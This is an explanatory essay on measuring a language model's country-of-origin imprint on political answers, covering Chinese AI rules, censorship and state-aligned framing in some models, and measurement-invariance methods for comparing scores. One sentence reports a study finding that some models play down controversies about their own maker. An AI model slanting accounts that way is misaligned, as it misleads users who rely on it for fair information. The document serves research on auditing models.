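# Measuring how a language model's country of origin shapes its political answers and values

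## What a country-of-origin imprint is

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. These models run assistants such as ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, and the DeepSeek app, from a Chinese company of the same name. People ask these assistants about politics and morality, and models from different countries sometimes answer differently. A country-of-origin imprint, or origin imprint, is the part of a model's political or moral answers that is due to the country where its developer built it. The imprint is hard to measure because differences in government between the developers' countries are only one possible reason for two models to score differently on the same political test. Their scores can also differ because a researcher questioned one in Chinese and the other in English, or because one did not give a clear answer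 to a third of the questions.

Buyers and governments now want this influence measured. Many Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, and companies elsewhere build products on them. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on the practice after a seven-month investigation. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on US servers, and one of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash, the food delivery company, has deployed 25 Chinese model families. The chairmen argue that a company that adopts a model also takes in its developers' "priorities, assumptions, and choices", and that anyone can download, adapt and rename a model and pass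 it on without disclosing its origin. Their twelve recommendations include a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and systematic testing of those models (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, puts the political worry more strongly, arguing that wide adoption embeds Communist Party ideology in foreign systems even if Beijing does nothing further. Chinese industry experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) call the inquiry an attempt to curb a competitor. Much of the House report concerns security and commercial dependence, and a model used to summarise complaints about holiday rentals will seldom have to answer questions about Taiwan. Still, whether a developer's assumptions remain in the model wherever it is used is an empirical question, and testing it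 requires a definition of what to look for.

### How a model comes to have answers

A developer first pretrains a model on an enormous body of text, adjusting its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until it predicts the next piece of text well. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with an answer or with five more questions in the same style.

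Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes the two usual methods. In one, the developer trains the model further on example instructions paired with good replies. In the other, people compare replies and the developer uses their preferences as a reward signal. Both methods change the weights that hold what the model learned in pretraining. Lin argues that the pretraining text already carries the norms and omissions of its sources, so the common picture of a neutral core under a removable layer of manners is wrong. If no neutral model exists, an imprint can only be a difference between models from different countries, and an American model is no more a neutral baseline than a Chinese one.

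The public rarely uses a model's weights directly. Most people use a company's service, which adds standing instructions that the user does not see and sometimes filters that stop or replace a reply. The service also chooses each reply partly at random, using the probabilities the model assigns, so the same question can get different answers. When a developer publishes the weights, outsiders can run the model without the company's service. This is usually called open weights, although the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) uses "open" for a range of releases, from the weights alone to packages that include the code and training data.

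A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to answer or says nothing relevant to the question. Both "I cannot discuss this topic" and a friendly paragraph about something else count as refusals.

### Three ways of asking

Researchers mostly use one of three methods to study a model's political answers. They can give the model a questionnaire of statements with answer options and let it reply freely. They can also instruct it to pick exactly one option, which makes the task a forced choice. Or they can give it an open writing task, such as a blog post on a statement, and judge which side the text takes.

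The choice matters. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tried all three with the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements with four grades of agreement and no neutral option. When they weren't told to choose, three of the four GPT models tested never picked an option. The paper also compared forced choice with open writing for two models. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements when it had to pick an option but mostly disagreed with them when it wrote an essay. For Mistral 7B, a small French model, the count was 23. These models date from 2023, and newer ones may be more consistent. But the same weights produced both sets of answers, so neither set can be the model's opinion in the way a person has an opinion. Röttger and colleagues advise researchers to limit their claims to a particular way of asking. The questions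 or tasks and their answer format are together called an "instrument", and a score means little unless its instrument is named.

### The definition

The origin imprint is the difference between the answers a model gives and the answers the same model would give, to the same question asked in the same way, if a developer in another country had built it. In symbols, let $Y_c(q)$ be the score of the answer to question $q$ when the developer works in country $c$. For China and the United States the imprint on that question is

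$$I(q) = \mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{China}}(q)] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{US}}(q)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over repeated answers and over the various companies in that country that might have built the model. The instrument and the prompt language, meaning the language of the question, are the same on both sides.

A workable reading of "the same model" holds fixed the things that make a model big or capable (its design, its size, the computing power behind it and the year) and lets vary whatever the country influences in what the model learns to say. Holding everything fixed, including the training text and post-training, would give the two developers identical weights and make the imprint zero by construction, while holding nothing fixed would count every difference between two companies as national. The line is sometimes blurry. For example, American export controls limit the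 chips that Chinese developers can buy, and a weaker model may answer political questions more clumsily. Strictly speaking, that clumsiness is also due to the country, but capability is held fixed because clumsiness isn't what people mean by a political imprint.

Nobody ever observes $I(q)$. Each model has one developer and one history, and the Qwen that an American company would have trained from scratch does not exist. What a researcher can observe is the gap between two different models:

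$$\text{observed gap} = \text{imprint} + \text{other differences between the models} + \text{artefact}$$

An artefact is a difference in scores that the measurement method itself produces. The sum is a simplification, because the terms can interact, but it shows the difficulty of explaining one measured number when three unknowns could have produced it.

In practice, the label "Chinese" or "American" refers to the developer country, where the organisation that trained the model is based. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026), an audit of four American and three Chinese models, uses this convention. It mainly analyses individual models and groups them by country as a secondary step. That priority is sensible because the label alone does not explain how a country influences a model's answers.

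### Law, choices and data

Law is one way a country can leave an imprint on a model, and China's law is explicit. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, a set of interim rules for generative AI services, has applied since 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires those who provide or use such services to uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of national, social and personal virtues. It also forbids content that incites subversion of state power or separatism, damages the national image, or undermines national unity and social stability, along with terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and harmful falsehoods. Article 14 is less well known but perhaps more important for measurement. It requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop it, report it to the authorities, and correct the problem by measures that include further training of the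 model. Filtering the app's output may therefore not be enough, and the correction can change the model's weights.

Article 17 also requires services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. According to the Guangzhou municipal government's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the provincial internet office passes a model's filing to the national one, while a company that only builds a public service on someone else's filed model completes a separate registration. Technical standards set out the details. The current one, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), has been in force since 1 November 2025 and covers training data, the model and the provider's safety measures.

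*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a study by the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, describes what this means for a developer. The provider submits a test set of 2,000 questions, and the model must either refuse or answer within official limits on at least 90% of them. It may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions. The provider also keeps a library of at least 10,000 keywords. By November 2025, 611 services had completed registration.

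Article 2 limits these rules to services for the public in mainland China and exempts organisations that develop models without offering them to that public. The rules would therefore cover an American company that served Chinese users, but not a Chinese company that published weights only for foreigners. They still affect users abroad when a developer trains one model for the Chinese market and gives the same weights to everybody. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, warns that products built on the open weights can inherit the model's restrictions without users' knowledge.

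Developers also decide for themselves who rates the replies, what guidelines the raters follow, how cautious to be, and which customers to please. CEIAS put questions about 37 countries and territories to four Chinese models and counted the answers in which material about China displaced the country in question. On the ten most sensitive topics, in English, this happened in 41% of answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, 35% from DeepSeek V3.2, about 14% from Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and 8% from Zhipu's GLM-5. The same regulator oversees all four companies. Part of the variation may come from the intermediary, OpenRouter, which forwards questions to different hosts, but a fivefold range is hard to explain if the law dictates the answers.

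American models also differ from one another. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) compares how models describe politically prominent people. It finds significant differences over progressive values among American models, and a division among Chinese models between those with a domestic focus and those with an international one. A company can also influence its models in ways unrelated to its country. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tests 21 models from seven companies and finds that some play down controversies about their own maker. In a study with one model per country, this kind of company-specific behavior would look like a national trait.

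The last carrier is data. A developer decides which websites, books and languages go into pretraining, and a developer that relies on the Chinese internet takes in text from which censors have already removed much. This can affect the model even if no official gives the developer an instruction. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* leaves open whether DeepSeek's restrictions come from such text, from post-training or from later filtering, and which stage contributes most is a separate research question. Data also crosses borders more easily than law does, so it can make models from different countries more alike.

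### Population, government, silence

Reports that a model has "Chinese values" can refer to three findings, any of which can occur without the others. The model may answer as the Chinese population does in surveys, repeat the Chinese government's positions, or say nothing on topics that the government restricts.

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave two standard surveys of moral and social values to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared their answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. All twenty models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model to play a Chinese person, changed this only slightly. An origin imprint is a difference between the Chinese and the American models, so if both groups resembled Americans to the same degree, there would be no imprint on these surveys, however much both differed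 from the Chinese public.

Yet Chinese models can repeat government language. When CEIAS asked Kimi K2.5 how Australia views the international order, the reply began with Australia but turned within a sentence to the leadership of the Communist Party and a "community with a shared future for mankind", a slogan of Xi Jinping's. This is compatible with the survey results because the surveys ask about topics such as fairness, loyalty and religion, on which the 2023 rules prescribe little. The rules mainly constrain answers on state-sensitive topics, which are those on which the developer country's government has an official position or restricts speech.

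Refusals and state-aligned framing can also move in opposite directions. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) measured both in models that handle images as well as text. When the researchers switched their prompts from English to Chinese, the share of replies with state-aligned framing rose from 5.85% to 15.98%, while refusals fell slightly, from 4.87% to 3.38%. Researchers who counted only refusals would have concluded that the models became slightly more open in Chinese. Developers have a reason to treat refusals and approved answers as substitutes, since both pass China's registration test.

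### Hard cases

A model's country of origin becomes ambiguous when a company in one country retrains an open model from another. The American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, and released the result as R1-1776, which *R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship in R1, uses as a comparison. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) assigns derived models to the country of their base family, which suits its purpose of tracing lineages across 1,981 models. In an audit of political answers, this convention leaves out the retraining, which may have changed the answers. Lin reports that independent groups have trained R1 on uncensored answers and obtained variants that refuse fewer political questions and keep their reasoning ability. The counterfactual definition raises two questions about R1-1776. The first is what its answers would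 be if DeepSeek had been an American company, and the second is what they would be if a Chinese company had done the retraining. Comparing R1 with R1-1776 helps answer only the second question. An auditor should record both countries.

The definition compares models on the same question asked in the same way, so a shift that comes with the prompt language is not an imprint, even when a model questioned in Chinese moves toward Beijing's positions. In the study of vision-language models, every model shifted that way, whatever its origin. Language may be the larger factor in general. In *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras et al., 2026), 11 models from five countries wrote about 74,000 passages in 16 languages. The prompt language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in where a model's neutral text fell as the choice of model did. An audit that tests each model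 in its home language therefore mixes a large language effect with any effect of origin.

Some models are trained on the outputs of a foreign model, a method called distillation. In their joint advisory *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The advisory concerns stolen capabilities, but a model that imitates American models' replies could also pick up their political tendencies. That might be one reason why Chinese models answer value surveys like Americans, though nobody has shown it. Under the definition, such a model is still Chinese. Any political answers it borrows reduce the true gap through the data channel, so a small measured gap would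 not be a measurement error.

The last case is one model in two forms, DeepSeek's official app and the downloadable weights. Lin explains that in the app, filters on the company's servers watch both questions and replies and can break off or overwrite an answer about Taiwan or the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Someone who downloads the weights avoids those filters, but *R1dacted* found censorship in the downloaded R1 too, and the related model DeepSeek-V3, running on Microsoft's cloud, gave censored replies to about 13% of 10,030 prompts chosen because they tended to trigger censorship in R1. The app and the weights can carry imprints of different sizes, so a claim has to name which of them it is about. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on American servers, so only the imprint in the weights matters there, while a tourist using DeepSeek's app is affected by both the weights and the filters. With closed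 models, researchers often cannot separate the effects of the weights from those of the filters, so *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* limits its conclusions to the behaviour of the deployed services.

### One gap and its rival explanations

Suppose a researcher wants to compare two models on order against liberty and writes 20 statements, to be answered with "agree" or "disagree". The score runs from 0 to 100, where 100 means siding with order every time. The American model, questioned in English, scores 41. The Chinese model, questioned in Chinese through its maker's app, scores 58. The numbers are invented, but the set-up is an easy one to fall into. The headline would be that the Chinese model is 17 points more authoritarian. Other things could have produced the 17 points:

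- The statements may not measure the same attitude in both models. "The state should protect families" could register as a point about welfare in one and about authority in the other.
- The Chinese model may simply agree more. Say that agreement counts toward order on 15 statements and toward liberty on 5. A model that agrees 20 percentage points more often, whatever the content, gains 15 points on the first group and loses 5 on the second, a net 10 points with no politics in them.
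- A translator may have turned "should" into "must", or picked a Chinese word for "order" with warmer associations than the English one.
- The American model might also have scored higher in Chinese.
- The Chinese model may have refused five statements, and the researcher averaged the other fifteen. If the five would have scored 30 on average, the full score is 51 and the gap shrinks from 17 points to 10.
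- If a third model sorted the replies into "agree" and "disagree", its own leanings may have decided the unclear ones.
- The app may have added hidden instructions or filters that the downloaded weights lack.
- The two models may differ in size, age or company policy, and two models from the same country might have stood 17 points apart as well.
- Another run, or a slightly different wording of the question, might have given 47 and 52.

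Each of the two explanations with worked numbers would remove about half of the gap by itself. Several explanations can hold at once, and some can work in the opposite direction and hide a real imprint, so a gap of zero would be no more conclusive than a gap of 17 points. The first explanation on the list takes priority because, if the 20 statements do not measure the same thing in both models, 58 and 41 are not on a common scale and there is no 17-point difference to explain.

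## Measurement invariance: when two scores can be compared

Long before language models existed, survey researchers faced the problem of comparing scores between groups. Suppose Germans average 3.2 and Americans 3.6 on a set of statements about immigration, with answers from 1 to 5. The Americans may think differently about immigration, or the statements may work differently in the two countries because of a translation, a local association or a national habit of agreeing. A questionnaire has measurement invariance if it works the same way in every group that answers it. Without measurement invariance, nobody can tell whether the 0.4-point difference comes from people's views or from the questionnaire.

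### Meredith's definition

The psychologist William Meredith gave the standard definition in 1993. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, restate it for readers in machine learning:

$$F(X \mid \xi, g) = F(X \mid \xi)$$

Here $X$ is the set of answers, $g$ is the respondent's group, $\xi$ (xi) is the trait, or underlying attitude, that the questionnaire should measure, and $F$ is the probability distribution of the answers. In words, respondents with the same attitude give the same distribution of answers, whatever group they belong to. For example, if 1,000 Germans and 1,000 Americans want exactly the same amount of immigration, and 30% of the Germans choose "agree strongly", about 30% of the Americans should too.

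An invariant questionnaire can still give two countries very different average scores, and the difference is then informative. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2022) warn in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* that two groups with different attitudes can also get the same score because the questionnaire is biased in favour of one of them.

Researchers cannot check the definition directly because they cannot observe the attitude. They therefore assume a simple link between attitude and answer, and test whether that link is the same in each group.

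### Intercepts and loadings

The usual assumption is a straight line. For statement $i$ in group $g$,

$$X_{ig} = \nu_{ig} + \lambda_{ig}\,\xi + \varepsilon_{ig}$$

The intercept $\nu$ is the expected answer from someone whose trait level is zero. A group with a higher intercept agrees with the statement more readily at every level of the trait. The loading $\lambda$ is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit, so answers to a statement with a loading near zero barely depend on the trait. The error $\varepsilon$ is everything else that affects the answer.

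Leitgöb and colleagues use three statements as an example: a country should welcome immigrants, support them on arrival and encourage them to come. A single attitude raises or lowers all three answers together. How much of the equation relating the attitude to the answers is the same across groups determines which comparisons a researcher may make.

| Level | What the groups share | Comparison it allows |
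|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same statements measure the same trait | None |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How the trait relates to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average levels of the trait |

With equal loadings, one step in attitude moves the answer equally far in both countries. A researcher can then compare how steeply attitudes to immigration change with age, because a constant shift in one country's answers doesn't change the slope. The shift does change the average, so comparing averages requires equal intercepts too. Strict invariance adds equal error variances. Meredith's full definition requires it, but comparing averages doesn't, and most applied researchers skip it.

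How much invariance an audit of language models needs depends on what it claims. The origin imprint $I(q)$ concerns the answers to one question. A claim about answers, such as "The Chinese models agree with this statement more often than the American models", can be made without assuming an underlying trait or invariance. Headlines nearly always make claims about a trait, such as "The Chinese models are more authoritarian", and these require scalar invariance between Chinese and American models.

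### A false difference of half a point

Suppose two groups answer four statements about order on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average trait level is the same, 2.5, and every loading is 0.8. In group A every intercept is 1.0. In group B it is 1.5, perhaps because a translator chose a friendlier word for "order". The expected averages are

$$\text{A: } 1.0 + 0.8 \times 2.5 = 3.0 \qquad \text{B: } 1.5 + 0.8 \times 2.5 = 3.5$$

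Group B scores half a point higher on attachment to order, even though the two groups have the same attitude. A researcher who assumes the intercepts are equal will attribute this difference to the trait and place group B $0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625$ trait units higher. On a scale from 0 to 100, the averages become 50 and 62.5. This false gap of 12.5 points would account for most of the hypothetical 17-point gap between an American and a Chinese model. A larger sample would not remove the error, because it would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

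If the friendlier word appears in only one of the four statements, Group B's average falls to 3.125. The error is then visible because the groups agree on three statements and differ by half a point on the fourth.

No such clue exists when all four intercepts shift together. The average answer to a statement is the intercept plus the loading times the average trait, so a half-point rise in every intercept and a 0.625-unit rise in the trait predict exactly the same data. Invariance tests detect statements that behave differently from the rest, so they cannot detect a shift that affects all statements in proportion to their loadings. A general tendency to agree is such a shift if every statement points the same way. Reverse-keyed items, on which agreement indicates the opposite attitude, make it possible to distinguish this tendency from a change in attitude, because extra agreement raises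 the score on some statements and lowers it on others, which no single change in attitude would do.

### How researchers test for invariance

The common method for testing measurement invariance is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. Factor analysis estimates loadings from the way answers vary together across respondents. If people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with another, a common trait may explain both. The multi-group version fits the equation to all groups at once. The researcher first lets every group have its own loadings and intercepts, then forces the loadings to be equal across groups, then the intercepts. Each restriction makes the equation fit the data somewhat worse, and the researcher checks whether the drop in fit is large.

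Researchers used to judge this with a chi-square test, but in large samples that test rejects invariance over trivial differences. Most now use the comparative fit index, or CFI, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much better the model fits than a baseline in which the statements are uncorrelated. By the usual rule, a level of invariance holds if the CFI drops by no more than about 0.01 from the level before. If the CFI drops from 0.970 to 0.965 when the researcher equalises the loadings, and then to 0.930 when the intercepts are equalised too, metric invariance holds but scalar invariance fails, so the researcher can compare slopes but not averages.

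A second approach goes statement by statement. Differential item functioning, or DIF, means that people with the same trait level answer a particular statement differently depending on their group. One way to find it is to add a direct effect of the group to the equation:

$$X_i = \nu_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \beta_i\,x + \varepsilon_i$$

where $x$ is 0 for group A and 1 for group B. If $\beta_i$ differs from zero, group B answers statement $i$ higher or lower than its attitude predicts. In the version of the example with one badly translated statement, $\beta$ is 0.5 for that statement and zero for the other three. Statisticians call this uniform DIF because the shift is the same at every trait level. When the loading differs between the groups, the shift grows or shrinks with the trait, and the equation needs a further term for the interaction of trait and group.

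The problem with "the state should protect families" is called differential item functioning (DIF). If a Chinese model agrees with that statement far more than its answers to the other 19 would predict, the statement probably measures something besides order and liberty.

### When invariance fails

Full invariance is rare in cross-national surveys, so researchers have developed alternatives such as partial invariance. This requires at least two statements to have equal loadings and intercepts across groups, lets the others differ, and compares the groups through the statements that match. Leitgöb and colleagues report disagreement over whether two are enough. Some studies found that they aren't, while a later simulation found that partial invariance works well under various conditions.

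Other methods tolerate small departures. The alignment method looks for the solution in which most loadings and intercepts match and a few differ clearly. According to Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, its inventors at first accepted comparisons in which up to 20% of these parameters differed, and later accepted more. All of these methods require a majority, or at least a core, of sound statements. If a translation or an answer format has distorted the whole questionnaire, they will base the comparison on distorted statements.

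Anchoring vignettes bring in information from outside the questionnaire. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) have respondents rate themselves and several briefly described fictional people on the same scale. Everyone rates the same fictional people, so differences in those ratings reveal differences in how respondents use the scale.

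Suppose a survey asks people how much say they have in government, on a scale from 1 to 5. Anna rates herself 3 and Bo rates himself 4. Both also rate a villager whose complaints the officials ignore; Anna gives the villager 2 and Bo gives 4. Anna therefore places herself above the villager and Bo places himself level with the villager, so Anna ranks higher than Bo relative to the villager, even though her raw score is lower. King and colleagues offer simple recoding of this kind and a statistical model that saves survey costs.

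The method assumes that respondents understand the vignettes alike and judge the invented people by the standard they apply to themselves. An auditor could try it on language models by having each model rate invented governments on a scale from order to liberty. But a developer's political choices may well affect those ratings too. If a Chinese model gives a mild rating to a government that jails a journalist, the rating could reflect a different use of the scale or the origin imprint itself, and a correction would remove both. Vignettes therefore seem safest on topics where nobody expects an imprint.

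### Does anyone need strict invariance?

The requirement has serious critics within survey research. In *Non-invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023, first published in 2021) argue that many failures of invariance tests come from arithmetic rather than culture. If nearly everybody in a country answers 9 or 10 on a scale that ends at 10, their answers vary too little to correlate strongly. The loadings then change even if people there understand every statement as others do. The difference in averages that researchers want to study would therefore cause the test to fail.

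The critics also dispute that a trait must lie behind the answers. The linear equation is a reflective model, in which an attitude causes the answers, so the answers should correlate. In a formative model, the score is a sum of components. Bratt gives the example of alcohol consumption, which a survey can measure by adding up units of beer, wine and spirits even if beer drinkers avoid wine. Correlations between the items prove little about such a total. The critics would judge it by whether it predicts other things that theory connects with it. They add that country comparisons use averages over many people, in which individual errors cancel out.

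Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, answer that Welzel and colleagues give too little theoretical reason to treat values as formative. They point out that factor analysis for ordered categories can handle answers crowded at the end of a scale. They also object that checking a score against other variables across countries already assumes comparable scores, so it cannot replace a test of comparability. Welzel and two of his co-authors maintain in their rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream*, that both a mathematical proof and an empirical illustration show non-invariance to be an artefact of differing group averages.

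Part of the dispute concerns Welzel's own index of emancipative values, which political scientists use to explain why some countries become effective democracies. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, tested the index on the World Values Survey and found that its scale is not invariant across countries or across broader cultural zones. He also found that it mixes different kinds of values that relate to democracy in different ways. One component, the "pro-choice" values (acceptance of divorce, abortion and homosexuality), was comparable across countries. So the remedy may be to use fewer items and make a narrower claim.

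A later study is closer to the order-and-liberty example. Sokolov (2021), in *Comparability of Formative Measures*, found that survey items on liberal notions of democracy reached partial metric but not scalar invariance, although the alignment method recovered the country averages quite precisely. Items on authoritarian notions of democracy failed even at the configural level, meaning that people's answers to them did not form the same single attitude across countries. This is a bad sign for using a human questionnaire to score models from different countries on authoritarianism.

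Bratt offers the best evidence that requiring invariance before comparing scores can be unnecessary. Using questions on social and political trust from the European Social Survey, with 546,954 respondents across 39 countries and 11 rounds, he found that plain country averages were practically indistinguishable from scores that allow for non-invariance. He warns that this depends on the data and that plain averages can make the results look more certain than they are. He also shows that a questionnaire can pass an invariance test and still not measure the same thing everywhere.

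The argument from averaging is the weakest part of the critics' case, at least for this purpose. Averaging removes random errors, but a shifted intercept is a systematic error that affects every respondent in the group, as in the worked example. The critics would still want evidence before reading a gap as a difference in attitude, but of a different kind, that the score predicts something beyond itself. Many tests of models' values offer little evidence of any kind. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviewed fourteen instruments for measuring the values or culture of language models, and only three came with statistics on whether their measurements were stable.

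### What counts as a respondent

Tests of measurement invariance assume a population of respondents. They estimate loadings from how answers vary together across people who differ in attitude, and it isn't obvious what takes the place of those people when the respondent is a language model.

Running one model 100 times is not equivalent to surveying 100 people, because every run uses the same weights. A statistics program will still accept the runs as 100 respondents. With random sampling switched on, the answers can vary between runs, but the variation is mostly noise in word choice, and there is no reason to expect it to follow the pattern of human disagreement about politics. Often the answers hardly vary. When Sühr, Dorner and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 60-item personality test 100 times, they had to drop 18 items because the answers to them never changed.

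Treating runs as independent respondents also exaggerates the evidence. Didenko and colleagues recall a formula from survey sampling, the design effect:

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho\,(\bar{n} - 1)$$

where $\bar{n}$ is the number of answers per unit and $\rho$ measures how alike the answers within a unit are. Take ten models with 100 runs each and a $\rho$ of 0.8. The design effect is 80.2, so the 1,000 questionnaires carry about as much information as 12 independent ones. More runs give a better estimate of each model's average and tell a researcher almost nothing new about models in general. Even the standard corrections need roughly 50 units to work well. With 11 to 20 models, Didenko and colleagues note, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 8% to 12% of the time.

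Some researchers create variation by having the model answer as different personas, such as a vegan who does yoga or a retired soldier. The answers then differ, but they show how the model portrays those people, not what positions it takes without a persona.

The remaining option is to count each model as one respondent. This fits the question about origin best, because the groups are then Chinese models and American models. Most published tests instead compare models with humans, which doesn't show whether a questionnaire works the same way across models. A questionnaire that fails completely between humans and models could still work the same way in Qwen and GPT, or it could fail there too. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues warn that invariance between models "cannot be taken for granted" when developers train them on different data.

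Country surveys have a thousand or more respondents per group. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* had ten models per country in its comparison of moral surveys, which is large for this kind of study. Ten respondents are too few for a factor analysis of 20 statements, let alone a test of equal intercepts. Thousands of models exist, but many are variants of a few pretrained ones, so including them adds little independent evidence. For now, nobody can properly test scalar invariance between Chinese and American models with the standard method, so it remains an assumption.

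### The Big Five on language models

Personality tests provide the clearest evidence of what happens when researchers give language models a questionnaire designed for humans anyway. The Big Five framework describes human personality using five traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave two Big Five questionnaires to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, an open model from the American company Meta.

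For the first experiment, they compared the models' answers with those of 1,015,342 people. They reversed the scores of the reverse-keyed items, so that a high score always meant more of the trait, and subtracted each respondent's average on these items from their average on the others. A consistent respondent gets about zero, while one who agrees with everything gets a large positive number. The human average was close to zero. GPT-4 scored 0.6 on the five-point scale, higher than 89% of the people. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5, and fewer than 1 in 200 people scored that high. These two models tended to agree both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted.

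The second experiment tested whether the models' answers had the same structure as people's. In human data, the 60 items of the BFI-2, a newer Big Five questionnaire, fall into five clear groups, one per trait. Sühr and colleagues had each model answer as 100 different personas, and also tried fixing the first answer to create variation. None of the models reproduced the five groups, though GPT-4 showed traces of them.

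With a single factor per trait, the fit statistics do not separate models from people. GPT-4's CFI was at most 0.78 and the human figure was 0.79, both well short of the 0.95 that researchers usually require. A model that gives each trait three sub-traits does separate them, raising the human CFI to 0.90 and cutting GPT-4's to 0.55 or less. When the test's designers added a factor for the tendency to agree, the human data came close to an acceptable fit or reached it, but the calculation did not converge with the models' data.

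Because the models failed at the configural level, Sühr and colleagues could not compare loadings and intercepts. Yet Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how consistent a scale's items are with one another, looked excellent, reaching 0.94 for Llama 2 against 0.87 for humans. A researcher who reported only alpha would have presented the test as more reliable on the model than on people.

These models are three years old, and the personas make it uncertain whose structure the second experiment measured. More recent work finds some improvement but no equivalence. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models answer workplace questionnaires in the role of real Lithuanian employees. The models reproduced the direction of relationships in the human data, such as the one between engagement and performance. But their answers varied less, with a standard deviation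 within one questionnaire of 0.79, against 1.19 for the employees. On an overall index of similarity to human data, the best model scored 0.81, about the same as a statistical formula that used no language model, while the employees' answers scored 0.89.

Squeezing answers toward the middle of the scale matters for comparisons by country if some models do it more than others. A model that avoids the ends of the scale will look moderate on every political questionnaire, whatever it writes elsewhere.

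### The case against human tests, and the replies

In a position paper that first appeared in July 2025, Sühr and colleagues generalise from such results and argue that researchers should stop giving human tests to AI. They write that a heart-rate monitor attached to a robot arm may show a number, but the robot has no pulse. They see a similar problem with psychological tests, whose designers chose and weighted the items using data from a particular human population. Their example is the item "inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which is meant to measure open-mindedness. Its loading on that trait is 0.60 in a human sample and 0.25 in 100 runs of GPT-4. With standardised scores, the square of the loading is the share of the variation that the trait explains, so open-mindedness accounts for 36% of the variation in people's answers and about 6% in GPT-4's.

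The 6% comes from repeated runs of one model, with all the weaknesses of that method, and the paper calls treating a model as a population disputable. The paper also makes a simpler argument that is harder to dismiss. On a balanced questionnaire, half of the items are reverse-keyed. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to everything scores 4 on half of the items and, after the reversal, 2 on the rest, for an average of 3. The average person also scores near the middle, so the model looks normal, and on a political test it would look like a centrist.

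Sühr and colleagues want tests made for AI instead. Contreras (2026) built one in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. He wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and put each item to 25 models 30 times. He treated each model as one respondent in the analysis and found five stable factors with high internal consistency (alpha of at least 0.93).

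Then he checked them against behaviour. The models replied to everyday prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of the replies. The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings was 0.09. For caution, which the raters judged most reliably, it was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Only wordiness showed a noticeable correlation, 0.40, and its margin of error included zero. With 25 models the individual figures are rough, and none of the items was political. Still, the result suggests that better items alone will not fix the questionnaire. When used on models, the questionnaire also fails the standard that Welzel and colleagues prefer, because its scores predict little outside the questionnaire itself.

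The best reply to the position paper is that many comparisons don't require an underlying trait. If one model declines to discuss Tiananmen in 80% of runs and another in 5%, the difference is real whether or not models have attitudes. An auditor can report such differences question by question, and can treat a total as a formative sum, like a count of units of alcohol. But the total then depends on which questions are included. Ten questions on Taiwan and ten on taxes give a different total from fifteen and five, and without an underlying trait there is no basis for deciding which mix is right.

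A related defence is to compare only how models rank, not the size of the gaps between them. Sühr and colleagues discuss this defence themselves, citing the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking hardly did. Didenko and colleagues found something similar for values. They gave twenty models scenarios with two defensible options, and eleven of the models also answered in Russian. The models kept their rank order across roles, topics, languages and sampling settings, even where absolute scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. If that holds elsewhere, it is much safer to say that a Chinese model ranks above an American one on a particular instrument than to say that the gap is 17 points.

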